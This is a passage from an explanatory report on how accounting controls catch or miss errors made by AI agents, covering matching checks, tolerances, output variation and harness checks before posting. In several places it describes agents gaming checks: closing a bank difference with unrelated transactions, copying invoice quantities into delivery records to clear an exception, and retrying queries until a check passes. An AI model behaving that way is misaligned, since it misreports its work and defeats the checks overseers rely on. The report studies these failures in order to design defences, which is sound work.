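A supplier's own statement is a better second figure. It lists the invoices, credit notes and payments in the supplier's books. *Supplier statement reconciliations*, by examiners at the accountancy body ACCA, describes a $415 purchase that may have been entered in the ledger as $145. With 20% sales tax, the ledger shows $174 and the statement shows $498. The $324 difference is a multiple of nine, as expected when digits are swapped. A statement can also reveal a missing credit note or an invoice recorded against another supplier. Some differences are only due to timing, such as a cheque still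 in the post.

The company depends on suppliers to send statements, and on someone to compare them with the ledger. If an accountant works down a list of suppliers with ledger balances, a new supplier whose only invoice the agent overlooked will not be on the list.

### Three-way match

A three-way match compares a supplier's invoice with the purchase order and the record of what arrived. Microsoft's *Three-way matching* states that the invoice price must be within a tolerance of the order price and the invoice quantity must equal the quantity received.

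In the first example in Microsoft's *Three-way matching policies*, a company orders five machines at $8,000 each, plus $3,000 for shipping. Five machines arrive. The invoice charges $8,100 per machine and $4,000 for shipping, which is $1,500 more than the order total. The unit price may exceed the order by up to 8% and the line total by up to 15%, so the invoice line passes and the company can post it. A unit price of $8,640 would also have passed, adding $3,200 to the ordered price of the machines. The checks in this example cover only the machines, so the 33% rise in shipping doesn't affect the result.

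The second example uses a 2% tolerance on unit prices. The software flags two computer mice priced at $41 each instead of $40, a 2.5% difference that adds $2 in total, but accepts 200 USB drives at $10.05 each instead of $10, a 0.5% difference that adds $10. Two computers on the same invoice also fail, although they have arrived and the price is right, because the worker who received them had not yet posted the receipt.

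A failed match doesn't always stop an invoice. Companies using Microsoft's software choose whether posting an invoice despite a discrepancy requires approval. Sage Intacct's *Match tolerances overview* describes a similar override that lets users with the right permission accept the difference and continue the transaction.

Microsoft expresses the tolerances in the first example as +8% and +15%. If a company tests only for prices above the order, it will not notice when its agent reads $8,100 as $810. A three-way match also does not check the expense account or the posting date, and it cannot cover bills without a purchase order, which often include rent and utilities. Because the process starts with an invoice, an invoice that the agent never entered produces no failed match.

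### Intercompany matching

When one company in a group charges another, the first records a receivable and the second a payable, and the two amounts should be equal. Comparing them will reveal a $5,000 charge that the agent posted in only one set of books, but not one that it misread as $500 and posted in both. This control is strongest when separate people or systems record the two sides from separate evidence, and that separation is lost when one agent keeps the books of the whole group.

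Intercompany matching also cannot detect the wrong-entity error from the first section. When the agent posts an outside supplier's invoice to a sister company's books, neither company has recorded a balance with the other, so there is nothing to match.

Even the basic comparison is difficult for large groups. For fiscal year 2025, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) could not give an opinion on the federal government's consolidated accounts. One of the three major obstacles GAO named was that the government could not adequately account for activity and balances between federal entities.

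### Comparison with earlier periods

Accountants also use flux analysis, in which they compare each account with the previous month or the budget and ask for an explanation of any large change. According to Corporate Finance Institute's *AI Agents for Month-End Close Automation*, agents can calculate the changes, find the largest causes and draft the explanations. Of the controls in this section, flux analysis covers expense accounts most broadly.

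Comparing an account's monthly totals can detect an omission without any outside record. If a company spends about $40,000 a month on repairs and investigates changes above 10%, a missing $5,000 invoice will trigger an investigation because it changes the total by 12.5%. In an account of $400,000, the same omission is a change of only 1.25% and won't be investigated. Real changes can also hide errors, for example when a new repair contract adds $5,000 in the same month that the agent omits a $5,000 invoice from an old one.

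For a monthly expense, the arithmetic is

change in recorded expense = real change + this month's error − last month's error

An error that recurs in the same amount cancels out when each month is compared with the one before, so the agent described in the previous section, which records $5,000 of repairs as machinery every month, could pass this comparison from February onwards.

### Errors that pass every check

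The controls that compare balances have a common form, and writing it down shows exactly which errors they miss. List the true account balances as a vector **x**, with debits positive and credits negative. If **e** is the vector of errors, the ledger shows **x** + **e**. Each check adds up certain balances and compares the result with a reference figure. Put the checks into a matrix C, with one row per check and one column per account. If the reference figures are right, the differences that the checks report are

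C(**x** + **e**) − C**x** = C**e**

The error passes when every component of C**e** is within its tolerance.

Suppose a company's ledger has four accounts: cash, payables, software expense and equipment. The company checks cash against the bank and payables against supplier statements, and it checks that all balances sum to zero. Its agent records a $12,000 laptop as software. Software expense is then $12,000 too high and equipment $12,000 too low, so **e** = (0, 0, 12,000, −12,000).

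| Check | Cash | Payables | Software expense | Equipment | Difference reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $0 |
| Supplier statements | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | $0 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | $0 |
| Asset register (added later) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −$12,000 |

The first three checks do not detect the error, and they would not detect it even if the laptop had cost $12 million, because the error is multiplied by zero in the first two rows and cancels in the third. Tightening their tolerances therefore cannot help. Adding a fourth check, against a register of the company's equipment, reveals the error.

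With tolerances of zero, the errors that pass every check form the null space of C, the set of all **e** for which C**e** = 0. Its dimension is the number of accounts minus the number of independent checks. With four accounts and three independent checks, the null space has one dimension, which here consists of shifts between software and equipment. With 200 accounts and 40 independent checks, it has 160 dimensions. A check is independent only if the others don't already imply its result, so testing the sum of cash and payables after testing each of them detects no additional errors.

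The register must also have its own source, such as a physical count or the delivery records. If someone copies it from the ledger's equipment account, it will also omit the laptop. In general, when the reference figures contain errors **r**, the checks yield C**e** − **r**, so an error present in both figures cancels out and goes undetected. Whether the reference figures are complete and independent cannot be determined from the matrix, because it depends on the inputs.

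Two mistakes can also keep each other from being detected, because C acts on their sum. This is why the agents in the previous section could close a bank difference with an unrelated transaction.

More detailed records make more errors visible in principle, but they need more checks. Suppose the company splits payables into one column per supplier. A $5,000 invoice posted to the wrong supplier now appears in **e** as +$5,000 and −$5,000. These cancel in a check on total payables, but a check on either supplier's balance reveals the error. The most frequent error that Tumpati and colleagues found was using the right accounts and amount with the wrong documents. Every component of **e** is then zero, so no check on balances can detect the error, however many rows the matrix has.

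### What tolerances let through

Companies set tolerances so that staff do not have to review every difference caused by rounding or small fees. The tolerances also let small errors through, and these add up if they mostly run in the same direction instead of offsetting each other.

Suppose the illustrative company accepts any difference of up to $5 on each of its agent's 10,000 monthly entries. If every entry is $5 too high, the total error is $50,000, a tenth of the $500,000 materiality threshold. If the errors are instead independent and equally likely to take any value between −$5 and +$5, each has a variance of 5² ÷ 3, or about 8.33. The variances of all 10,000 errors add up to about 83,333, and the square root of that sum gives a standard deviation of about $289 for the total error. In 95% of months, the total error would be within about $570 of zero.

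The worst case is about 173 times the standard deviation, so it matters a great deal whether the errors are closer to the worst case or to being independent. With *n* entries, an average error of μ and a standard deviation of σ, the total error has a mean of *n*μ and a standard deviation of σ√*n*, so the bias grows in proportion to the number of entries and the random part only with its square root. An agent that rounds currency conversions in one direction, with an average error of $1, will be off by about $10,000 after 10,000 entries. Agents that apply the same faulty rule to every entry are closer to this case than to the independent one.

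A company can test for bias by recording accepted differences in one account. Sage Intacct, for example, can post price differences that users accept to a dedicated tolerance account. If all differences under $5 went to such an account, its balance would exceed $600 in either direction in fewer than one month in twenty under the independent model. A balance that large would give the company reason to look for a common cause long before the total approached $50,000.

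Percentage tolerances allow much larger differences. A 2% tolerance on $50 million of entries allows up to $1 million, twice the materiality threshold, if all the differences go the same way. Some of that may come from real price increases by suppliers, but matching cannot distinguish these from numbers the agent misread.

### Exact matches that are chance

When no single open item matches a bank line, software can search for a group of open items that adds up to it. With enough open items, some group will add up to almost any amount, so an exact total may convince an accountant even when the match is wrong.

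Suppose a company has 25 open items, with amounts spread evenly between $0 and $20,000, and needs to explain a difference of about $125,000, half their total. Each item is either in a group or out of it, so there are 2²⁵, or about 33.5 million, possible groups. How many of these groups add up exactly to the difference?

If a coin toss decides whether each item joins a group, an item of amount *a* contributes *a* or nothing with equal probability, so its contribution has a mean of *a*/2 and a variance of *a*²/4. For 25 items with amounts spread evenly up to $20,000, the group's total has a mean of $125,000. The average of *a*² is 20,000² ÷ 3, so the total has a variance of 25 × 20,000² ÷ 12 and a standard deviation of about $28,900, or 2.89 million cents.

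With this many items, the totals roughly follow a bell curve. The curve's height at its centre is 1 ÷ (√(2π) × 2.89 million), so about one group in 7.24 million hits any given cent there. Multiplying by the number of groups gives

2^N ÷ √(2π × Σa² ÷ 4) = 33.5 million ÷ 7.24 million ≈ 4.6

About five groups therefore match the difference to the cent, and at most one can be the true explanation. Sasamoto, Toyoizumi and Nishimori, in *Statistical Mechanics of an NP-complete Problem*, derive a general formula that reduces to this one when the target is half the total. They warn that their formula is an approximation for long lists and may fit poorly when the predicted count is close to one. The 4.6 is best read as an average over many such lists, since some will have two matching groups and others nine. The calculation also assumes the cents are effectively random. If every item is a whole number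 of dollars, a whole-dollar difference has about 460 matches.

The expected number of combinations of items that add up to a given total by chance rises quickly with the number of items. For amounts up to $20,000 in cents, it passes one at about 23 items and reaches about 135 at 30 items and about 120,000 at 40. *The Easiest Hard Problem* describes an abrupt transition in the related task of splitting a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums. Exact solutions are practically absent when the numbers have many digits relative to the length of the list, and abundant when they have few.

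An exact match is good evidence when the difference is small, because few groups of these 25 items add up to so little. For a $5,000 difference, the expected number of chance matches to the cent is only about 0.0001. A tolerance of $5 either way accepts 1,001 different totals instead of one, which raises the expected number of chance matches to about 0.1 for the $5,000 difference and about 4,600 for the $125,000 one.

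An experiment at J.P. Morgan, run for a different purpose, shows on a larger scale how unrelated items can match by chance. *The Subset Sum Matching Problem* (Wu, Torres and colleagues, 2025) tested algorithms that match groups of numbers in one list with groups in another by their totals alone. The test data were random numbers between −100 and 100, so any match was a coincidence. With 100 numbers in each list and a tolerance of 0.0001, the best algorithm took about 22 seconds and scored 209.6 on average. The score is the number of matched items plus the number of matches. Since each match uses at least two items, the algorithm must have matched an average of at least about 140 of the 200 numbers. The paper reports that most real reconciliation problems have fewer than 100 items, and it presents matching by amount as something to combine with other information about each transaction.

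That other information works by shrinking the set of possible groups. Starting from the 25 open items and a difference near half the total of whatever items remain, the expected number of exact chance matches is:

| Items that may form a group | Possible groups | Expected chance matches |
|---|---|---|
| All 25 | 33.5 million | 4.6 |
| 10 within the date window | 1,023 | 0.0002 |
| 5 from the same counterparty | 31 | 0.00001 |

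Limiting the size of a group also reduces chance matches. If a group can contain at most three items, the 25 items form only 2,625 possible groups, and the expected number of chance matches is at most about 0.001. If a reference names the invoices, only one group needs to be tested.

These figures assume that dates and names are correct and unrelated to the amounts. Twelve rent payments of $5,000 to the same landlord have the same amount and counterparty, so only the date or reference can tell them apart. A reference is not evidence that a match is correct if the agent copied it from the bank line into the ledger to complete the match. It is safer to accept a match automatically only when no other group qualifies, and to send the rest to a person with the alternatives listed.

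### Errors and controls

The table covers each error separately, and its entries apply when the reference records are right and the difference exceeds the tolerance. "Cash" means the bank reconciliation detects the error only in entries that affect cash. "One side" means a comparison detects the error only if it is in just one of the two records. "If large" means the error is detected only if the change stands out from normal variation. Three-way matching applies only to purchases with an order, and intercompany matching only to charges within the group.

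| Error | Trial balance | Bank reconciliation | Subledger tie-out | Supplier statement | Three-way match | Intercompany matching | Earlier periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong amount on both sides | No | Cash | One side | Yes | Yes, if it also tests for low prices | One side | If large |
| Wrong expense or asset account | No | No | No | No | No | No | If large |
| Wrong period | No | Cash | One side | Yes | No | One side | If large |
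| Wrong entity | No | Cash | No | Yes | Yes | No | If large |
| Wrong counterparty | No | Cash, if it compares payees | No | Yes | Yes | One side | No |
| Duplicate | No | Cash | One side | Yes | Yes | One side | If large |
| Omission | No | Cash | One side | Yes | No | One side | If large |
| Debit and credit swapped | No | Cash | One side | Yes | No | One side | If large |
| Right amount, wrong evidence | No | No | No | No | Only if the order differs | No | No |

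## What financial controls assume about their inputs

Every "yes" in the table above depends on where the two figures being compared come from. A bank reconciliation that shows no difference is reassuring only if the agent read the whole statement and the ledger balance came from a separate source. Companies seldom write these conditions down, because the clerks who typed entries and the fixed programs that processed them mostly met the conditions. An agent can violate any of these conditions without causing a check to fail.

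### Complete data

Suppose an agent must record an accrual for every delivery that arrived without an invoice. There are 130, worth $5,000 each, but the software returns only the first 100 (the next section covers this fault), so the agent leaves $150,000 of liabilities off the books. A check that compares the accrual with the agent's list shows no difference, because the same 30 deliveries are missing from both. A clerk who knew the warehouse might have noticed that the list was short.

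A list can also contain every record and still not reflect everything that happened. *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) gives an example. It was published by COSO, a US private-sector body whose framework many companies use to assess their controls. In the example, an accounting team uses AI to estimate accruals from past invoices. A supplier switches from monthly to quarterly bills, but the AI still treats invoices as a complete record of costs and fails to record the monthly accrual. A comparison with earlier periods reveals the omission, but the close takes longer and the team has to make an adjustment the following month.

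### Fixed meanings

A control also relies on each field and account number keeping the meaning it had when someone set the control up. In another of COSO's examples, a freight carrier changes the layout of its data, and fuel surcharges disappear from the company's cost reports. The company then adds a nightly check that every expected field has arrived.

That check would not detect a change in what a field means. Suppose a supplier's "total" column used to include 20% sales tax and now excludes it. The column shows $6,000, and the agent still divides by 1.2, recording a purchase of $5,000 plus $1,000 of tax. The entry balances and the amounts look plausible, but the company owes $7,200.

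Account numbers can change meaning too. If the company renumbers its accounts in July, so that 6100 is now travel instead of repairs, an agent that copies June's entries will charge repairs to travel. The ledger software accepts the entries because 6100 is still a valid account.

### Separate sources

A company orders five machines at $8,000 each. The supplier delivers four but bills for five. The three-way match, which compares the order, the delivery record and the invoice, would fail if a warehouse worker recorded four. But if nobody has recorded the delivery, an agent told to clear the exception may copy the quantity from the invoice into the delivery record. All three documents then show five, and the company pays $8,000 for a machine it didn't receive.

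Adding a second agent to check the first helps less than it seems to. Suppose one agent enters 10,000 invoices, another rereads them, and each misreads 2%. If their mistakes are independent, only about 4 invoices (10,000 × 0.02 × 0.02) will be misread by both, and the two wrong figures will rarely match. But if both agents use the same model and, say, half of the mistakes come from layouts that always mislead it in the same way, about 100 wrong figures will match and pass. The accounting firm KPMG warns in *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (2026) that a single flaw in a shared model can affect every agent at once, whereas people in a team bring different perspectives. An agent may also accept another agent's wrong output because checking it is not part of its task.

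### One entry per instruction

A clerk who types in a stack of 50 invoices can check that the ledger has 50 new entries, but an instruction such as "record the March invoices" contains no number to check against.

Retries can also record the same transaction twice. If the connection fails after the ledger has posted an entry but before the agent receives confirmation, the agent may try again. Ledger software can refuse a second request that carries the same key, as the next section explains. Without such a key, a filter that rejects identical entries may miss the duplicate, because the second attempt can differ from the first. If the agent debits repairs the first time and machinery the second, the filter accepts both.

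One event can also lead to entries in several systems. *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap* (Acciarri and Sullivan, 2026), an article for the accounting firm PwC, describes a technology company where closing a sale triggered a chain of agents that posted the revenue, bought services from outside suppliers and raised sales commissions. Each action took place in a different system with valid permission. After nine months, an internal audit found 87 deals on which the commission exceeded the profit.

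The article does not name the company or present any data, so the case is best read as an illustration. The commission entries may have been correct, since the company may have owed the money. But no control compared all the entries for one deal with each other. Acciarri and Sullivan recommend giving each transaction an identifier that stays the same across systems, which would make that comparison possible.

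### Scattered errors

In an office with ten bookkeepers, one person's misunderstanding affects about a tenth of the work. An agent that handles every entry applies its misunderstandings to all of the work, so its errors add up instead of partly cancelling out.

Suppose the illustrative company's agent treats credit notes, which reduce what the company owes a supplier, as ordinary invoices. In a month with 40 credit notes of $7,000 each, the agent overstates expenses by $14,000 per note, because it adds $7,000 instead of subtracting it. The total overstatement is $560,000, above the company's $500,000 threshold, although 99.6% of the month's 10,000 entries are correct.

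A reviewer who checks a few of an agent's entries and finds one wrong credit note should look for every other entry to which the same mistake could apply. If the error was a tired clerk's slip, the reviewer may reasonably correct that one note and move on.

### Why auditors test automated controls only a few times

The last assumption is that the same input gives the same output. Auditors rely on this assumption when they test a control a few times and trust it for the whole year.

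Suppose a program blocks any invoice priced more than 8% above the order. An auditor enters one invoice at 7% above and one at 9% above, and only the second is blocked. Because the program applies the same comparison to every invoice, these two tests are strong evidence of how it handles the other invoices that year, as long as nobody changes it. A person who does the comparison by hand might do it well in March and skip it in December, so the auditor needs examples from throughout the year.

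The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards for auditors of US public companies, applies this reasoning in *AS 2201*. Under that standard, an automated control generally carries less risk than a manual one if the company's general IT controls work, and auditors need less evidence for lower-risk controls. General IT controls govern who can change programs, who can access them and how they run.

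In later years the auditor can do even less testing by using benchmarking. The auditor first tests the control to set a baseline. If the general IT controls remain effective and the auditor verifies that the control has not changed since the baseline, the auditor may conclude, without repeating the tests, that the control still works. Benchmarking suits a control that corresponds to a defined program in stable software, where a reliable record shows when the program was last changed. It works especially well for purchased software that customers cannot modify.

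The standard also covers programs that stop working without being changed. A control that calculates interest depends on its table of rates. A control designed for positive amounts fails once credits appear in the account, much as the agent above fails on credit notes. Auditors must therefore set a new baseline from time to time. The PCAOB adopted the standard in 2007, long before companies used language models in accounting. An amendment taking effect on 15 December 2026 concerns audit planning and leaves the passage on benchmarking unchanged.

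### When a language model performs or feeds the control

Auditors test a few invoices to learn how a control will handle thousands of others. This works for a program that compares an invoice's price with the order, because anyone can read the rule and see that nothing else matters. It works much less well when a language model decides whether an invoice is acceptable, even if the model always gives the same answer to the same input. The model may respond to the supplier's name, the page layout or the wording of a description. Nobody can inspect the model to see which invoices it treats alike, so a correct decision on one invoice is weak evidence about the next.

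It is also harder to show that a model-based control has not changed, because its behaviour depends on the model, its instructions and the documents it retrieves. COSO notes that all of these can change often, and asks companies to record the versions and approve changes. A company can do this for its own instructions but has less control over a model that a vendor runs. KPMG warns that customers may not be able to see important safeguards over the model, and that a SOC 1 report, the usual assurance report on a service provider's controls, may not cover all the risks of agents.

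Acciarri and Sullivan reach a similar conclusion about testing. Periodic tests are enough for traditional controls because those controls follow stable rules, but agents can behave differently when their inputs or context change. They recommend continuous monitoring, broader samples and defined limits on acceptable variation. This seems right, though it reduces the advantage of automation, since a company would have to test an agent's work throughout the year, much as it tests a person's. Under PCAOB rules, a model could fail occasionally and still qualify as an effective control. But the same rules forbid auditors to infer that a control works because nobody detected an error, even over a full year.

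More often, a model only supplies the input. Suppose the price program is still ordinary code, but an agent reads the price from the invoice. The order price is $8,000, so the limit is $8,640 and an invoice for $8,800 should fail. If the agent misreads the invoice as $8,080, the program correctly accepts that number. The auditor's two tests of the program remain valid, but they don't cover the agent's reading, which needs its own test.

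COSO makes a related distinction between using AI and relying on it. If AI matches journal entries to documents and a manager approves the entries after seeing only the AI's output, the company is relying on the AI. It should then keep the instructions, settings and model version, explain how it chose its samples, and retain evidence that the control worked. If the manager repeats the matching on all the entries or on a sample, COSO does not count this as reliance and accepts less evidence. That seems too lenient for samples, because if the manager rechecks 50 of 10,000 matches, the other 9,950 still depend on the AI.

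KPMG (2026) distinguishes COSO's frameworks, which set authoritative expectations, from guidance on how to apply them. This document is guidance, so companies do not have to treat it as a set of rules.

### Why the output varies at temperature zero

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives every possible next token a score. A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice. At temperature zero the model takes the token with the highest score, so identical requests should produce identical text. In practice they often don't, for several reasons:

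- **Rounding.** Computers round after each step of a long sum, so the order of the steps matters. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, because each 4 disappears in the rounding, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010.
- **Batching.** A server processes requests from several users together to save time. The size of the group can change the order of the sums, and therefore the scores, so an answer can depend on how busy the server is.
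- **Retrieval order.** An agent that searches documents may receive the same results in a different order, which changes the text that the model reads.
- **Version changes.** A provider may update the model or the software that runs it.

The rounding differences are tiny, but they matter when two tokens have almost equal scores. If "repairs" and "machinery" are nearly tied, a difference in a late decimal place can decide which account the agent debits. Everything the model writes afterwards depends on that choice.

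*LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) cites a test by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, in which a 235-billion-parameter model received the same request 1,000 times at temperature zero and gave 80 different answers. The lab traced the variation mainly to batch size and wrote software whose results do not depend on batch size. A company that runs its own model can use such software, but one that rents a model usually has to take what the provider offers. Many agents also run at higher temperatures. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) used a temperature of 1.0 in its tests because that is the default at most providers.

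### The output-drift study

Khatchadourian and Franco, who work at IBM, tested how much the output of five models varied on financial tasks. The models answered questions about the annual reports of three banks, wrote client summaries in a fixed format and turned questions into database queries. Each model did each task 16 times at temperature zero and 16 times at 0.2, which makes 480 runs. The researchers counted outputs as identical only if they matched character for character. At temperature zero, the shares of identical outputs were:

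| Model | Questions on annual reports | Database queries | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Granite-3 8B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Medium | 56.3% | 100% | 87.5% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

With only 16 runs per cell, these figures are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval is 80.6% to 100% for a result of 100%, and 3.5% to 36% for a result of 12.5% (2 of 16 runs). The gap between the two small models and GPT-OSS 120B is still far too large to be due to chance.

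The evidence doesn't support the researchers' conclusion that very large models are unsuitable for regulated financial work because variation is built into their architecture. They tested only one model of 120 billion parameters, through one provider, so they could not separate the effect of size from the effect of the serving software. Thinking Machines Lab's result also suggests that much of the variation comes from how a provider runs a model. All five models are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about the models that companies use today.

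Khatchadourian and Franco acknowledge that their study did not measure whether the answers were right. They did check the totals from database queries, but accepted differences of up to 5%, which they describe as reflecting materiality. For the illustrative company's $50 million of entries, 5% would be $2.5 million, five times the company's threshold.

### Repeatability and correctness

An agent that records every repair as machinery will pass a character-for-character comparison of its outputs, because it records them wrongly in the same way every time. The same comparison counts it as a failure if one output describes a repair invoice as "machine repair, March" and another as "March repair of machine", even when both lead to the same entry.

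Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, propose comparing only the properties that later steps use. If π(y) stands for those properties of an output y, two outputs are equivalent when

π(y) = π(y′)

For a journal entry, π would include the company, accounts, amounts, date, counterparty and supporting document, but not the wording of the description. If a company leaves the supporting document out of π, two entries that cite different invoices count as equivalent, so the comparison cannot detect the most common error in the FinBalance test.

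How consistent an agent appears depends on whether one compares its decisions or its tool calls. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026), a later study by one of the IBM researchers, analysed 2,957 runs on invented compliance and data-repair cases. On the data-repair cases, Claude Sonnet 4 made the same decision in all three attempts 84% of the time, but used the same tools in the same order only 26% of the time. In one case with a negative trade price, it decided to quarantine the record every time, but called the tool that alerts a person in only one of the three attempts. GPT-OSS 20B did the opposite on three compliance cases, using the same sequence of tools but reaching different decisions.

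Perfect scores in the study may overstate a model's consistency. The model Granite 3.3 repeated its decision on all 50 compliance cases without looking anything up. But when the test software could not find a valid decision in a model's answer, it filled in a default. The records do not show where this happened, so some of the agreement may come from the software. Unanimity is also more likely with fewer attempts. Khatchadourian calculates that a model that gives its usual answer 90% of the time will be unanimous in 73% of cases with three attempts, but in only 43% with eight.

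Making a model repeatable can even hide errors that comparing two runs would catch. Suppose the illustrative company's agent gets 200 of its 10,000 entries wrong. It gets 150 wrong every time because it misapplies a rule. The other 50 errors come from 100 entries for which it picks the right one of two accounts half the time. If the company runs the agent twice, the runs will disagree on about 50 of those 100 entries, and a person who checks them will find about 25 errors in the first run. The remaining 175 errors pass because both runs give the same wrong answer. If the company instead makes every run identical, there will still be about 200 errors, but no disagreements to investigate.

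### Fixed outputs and written rules

A company that wants predictable entries can try to make the model's output repeatable, or it can have the model write a rule once and let ordinary code apply it. Repeatable output helps an auditor reproduce a past decision, but it is less useful for predicting the next one, because the next invoice will have a different number, date and description.

Restricting what an agent may do can also reduce variation. *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* (2026) describes agents whose tool calls were already nearly identical between runs, but whose plans still varied in wording. When the harness rejected any plan that did not follow a fixed format, all four tested set-ups became fully reproducible and the agents completed more tasks. However, much of the variation this removed was in wording that never affected execution, and a plan in the right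 format can still name the wrong account.

With written rules, the model does its work in advance. For example, it might study past invoices and propose that any bill from a certain supplier with "repair" in the description be posted to repairs expense. An accountant reads the rule, tests it on last year's entries and approves it. Mandl and colleagues describe this approach, called compiled AI, as the extreme case in which all variation ends before the process runs.

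Suppose 200 such rules cover 8,000 of the illustrative company's 10,000 monthly entries, with 40 entries per rule. Accountants can read 200 rules, but not 8,000 decisions every month. If two rules are wrong, 80 entries a month will be wrong. A model that decides each entry separately with a 2% error rate would get 160 wrong. These rates are illustrative, and the rules could easily do worse, since one bad rule for a large supplier could cause a material error by itself. But correcting that rule fixes every later entry it covers.

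The other 2,000 entries fit no rule, so the model or a person still has to decide them. An agent may also have to read the supplier and description from each invoice, and if it misreads them, the code will always apply the wrong rule.

Written rules restore most of the auditor's reasoning for the entries they cover. An auditor can read each rule, test it with a few entries and check when someone last changed it. This works only if the agent cannot change the rules on its own. COSO recommends that companies keep a version history of the rules, require approval for changes and plan how to restore an earlier version.

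## Checks and limits applied before an entry is posted

The harness runs every tool call an agent makes, so it can test a proposed entry and refuse to send it to the ledger. The checks described here work only if the agent has no other way to post to the ledger, such as its own login to the accounting system.

### One accrual on its way to the ledger

The accrual from the previous section covers 130 deliveries, worth $5,000 each, that had arrived by 31 March without an invoice. The agent should debit inventory and credit accrued liabilities by $650,000, but it has read records for only 100 of them, so it proposes $500,000.

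The harness first checks that the data is complete. Intuit's QuickBooks documentation, *Query operations and syntax*, describes a typical limit. A query returns 100 records by default and at most 1,000. A separate query counts the matching records. The harness runs this kind of count, finds 130 deliveries, and fetches the missing 30 before the agent recalculates.

The entry must next satisfy some simple rules. The accounts must be active and suitable for an accrual, the entry must name the right company, the books for March must still be open, and debits must equal credits. Ordinary code then multiplies the quantities in the delivery records by the prices and compares the total with the agent's figure.

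When an agent proposes several related entries, the code has to recalculate their combined effect. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested four current models on tasks at simulated banks. In one task, the models charged a customer twice for the same fees in 27 of 32 attempts. They deducted the fees from a refund and then charged them again as a separate item. Each entry looked reasonable by itself, but together they usually left the customer $344.20 short.

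The harness also checks every delivery record that the agent cites as evidence. The record must exist, belong to this company and be dated no later than 31 March. It must not already have a posted invoice or support another accrual. These checks would catch some of the wrong citations that were so common in the FinBalance test, namely those where the document's supplier, date or amount differs from the entry's.

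The duplicate check then looks for an earlier entry for the same event. It identifies an accrual by company, month and type, and an invoice by supplier and invoice number. It ignores the accounts and the description because an agent may choose different ones on a second attempt.

Suppose the company lets the agent post entries of up to $1,000 without approval. The accrual is far above that limit, so the harness sends it to a person. After approval it posts the entry, reads it back from the ledger and compares every field, including the reversal due on 1 April. In pseudocode:

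```
function post_once(event, entry):
    records = read_all_pages(event.query)
    require size(records) == count(event.query)
    require accounts are active and allowed for event.type
    require entry.company == event.company
    require period_is_open(entry.date)
    require sum(entry.debits) == sum(entry.credits)
    require entry.amounts == recalculate(records)
    require cited documents exist, fit the entry, and are unused elsewhere

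    key = load_or_create_key(event)    # saved before the first attempt
    require no entry for this event exists under another key

    if entry is above a limit:
        require approved_fingerprint == fingerprint(entry)

    result = send(entry, key)          # after a timeout: same entry, same key
    require read_from_ledger(result.id) == entry
```

If a "require" line fails, the harness stops and sends the entry to a person. The last line runs after posting, so a failure there has to trigger an alert. An entry that passes every line can still be wrong, for example if it records a laptop as software.

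### Data that looks complete

The count of 130 is useful only if the interface applied the filter it received. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) tested 15 public research interfaces, such as databases of genes and chemical compounds. When a filter was misspelled or misnamed, ten of the interfaces ignored it and reported success. In the worst case, an interface returned 2,921,148 records instead of 4,225, about 691 times as many. Six of the 14 interfaces testable for page size returned fewer records than requested without an error, and three ignored a filter whose value contained a typo. In all, 11 of the 15 had at least one such silent fault.

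A well-formed response with a wrong count contains no sign of the error, so the harness has to send more queries. SilentGuard, the system that Dip and colleagues built, uses an identity that holds on any interface that applies its filters correctly. If N(A and B) is the number of records that meet conditions A and B, then

N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A)

If the interface ignores the last condition, both terms on the left equal N(A), so their sum is twice what it should be. SilentGuard repeats the test for each condition in the query.

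The researchers gave agents 36 counting tasks on a catalogue of 400 records and made the interface fail silently in six ways. Seven open-weight models produced these results under the faults:

| What happened after a failed check | Wrong answers, average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no check) | 74.0% | 32–87% |
| The agent received a warning | 70.1% | 19–87% |
| It received a warning and could answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 0–59% |
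| The harness withheld the value | 1.7% | 0–3.7% |

The warnings failed even though the agents noticed them. After a warning, the agents' stated confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.43, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. A separate judge model flagged 82.4% of the faulty runs when it could see the results of the extra queries, but the agents still reported the flagged count in 77.4% of those cases. When the harness blocked whatever the judge flagged, the share of wrong answers fell to 6.1%. Without the extra queries, blocking still left 70.8% of answers wrong because the judge had no evidence.

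Hiding the failed value also matters in SilentGuard. In a variant that accepted only checked counts but left the failed value visible, the rate of wrong answers ranged from 0.5% to 24.8% depending on the model, because agents tried other queries until one passed. The models that closed a bank difference with unrelated transactions behaved similarly.

SilentGuard prevents wrong answers mostly by declining to answer. On tasks with faults, correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%, and 95.8% of runs ended with "cannot be determined". On tasks without faults, accuracy stayed at 84.9%. This is a good trade-off for a ledger, because a person can handle an entry that the harness holds back. Without the check, three newer models from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family did as badly as the open models, and SilentGuard cut their wrong answers from 70.2% to 0.5%.

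The method worked less well on faults it was not designed for. After finalizing the method, Dip and colleagues wrote six new kinds of fault and ran the harness on them without a model. Wrong answers fell only from 61.1% to 24.5%, because some of the faults keep the identity true. A version that tried to repair the count by another route did worse, returning 49 wrong numbers marked as verified. On nine real interfaces, where agents worked from documentation with one misnamed filter, wrong answers by the open models fell from 89.8% to 21.3%. A much simpler check, which rejects any filter name missing from the interface's published list, reduced them to 21.0% on its own.

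All of these tests concern counts and lists, mostly of scientific records, and none involved posting a journal entry. The researchers list a check that reads back what an agent has written, but they did not test it. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often accounting interfaces fail. The identity still applies to those interfaces, because it depends only on how filters work.

### The count identity as a ledger query

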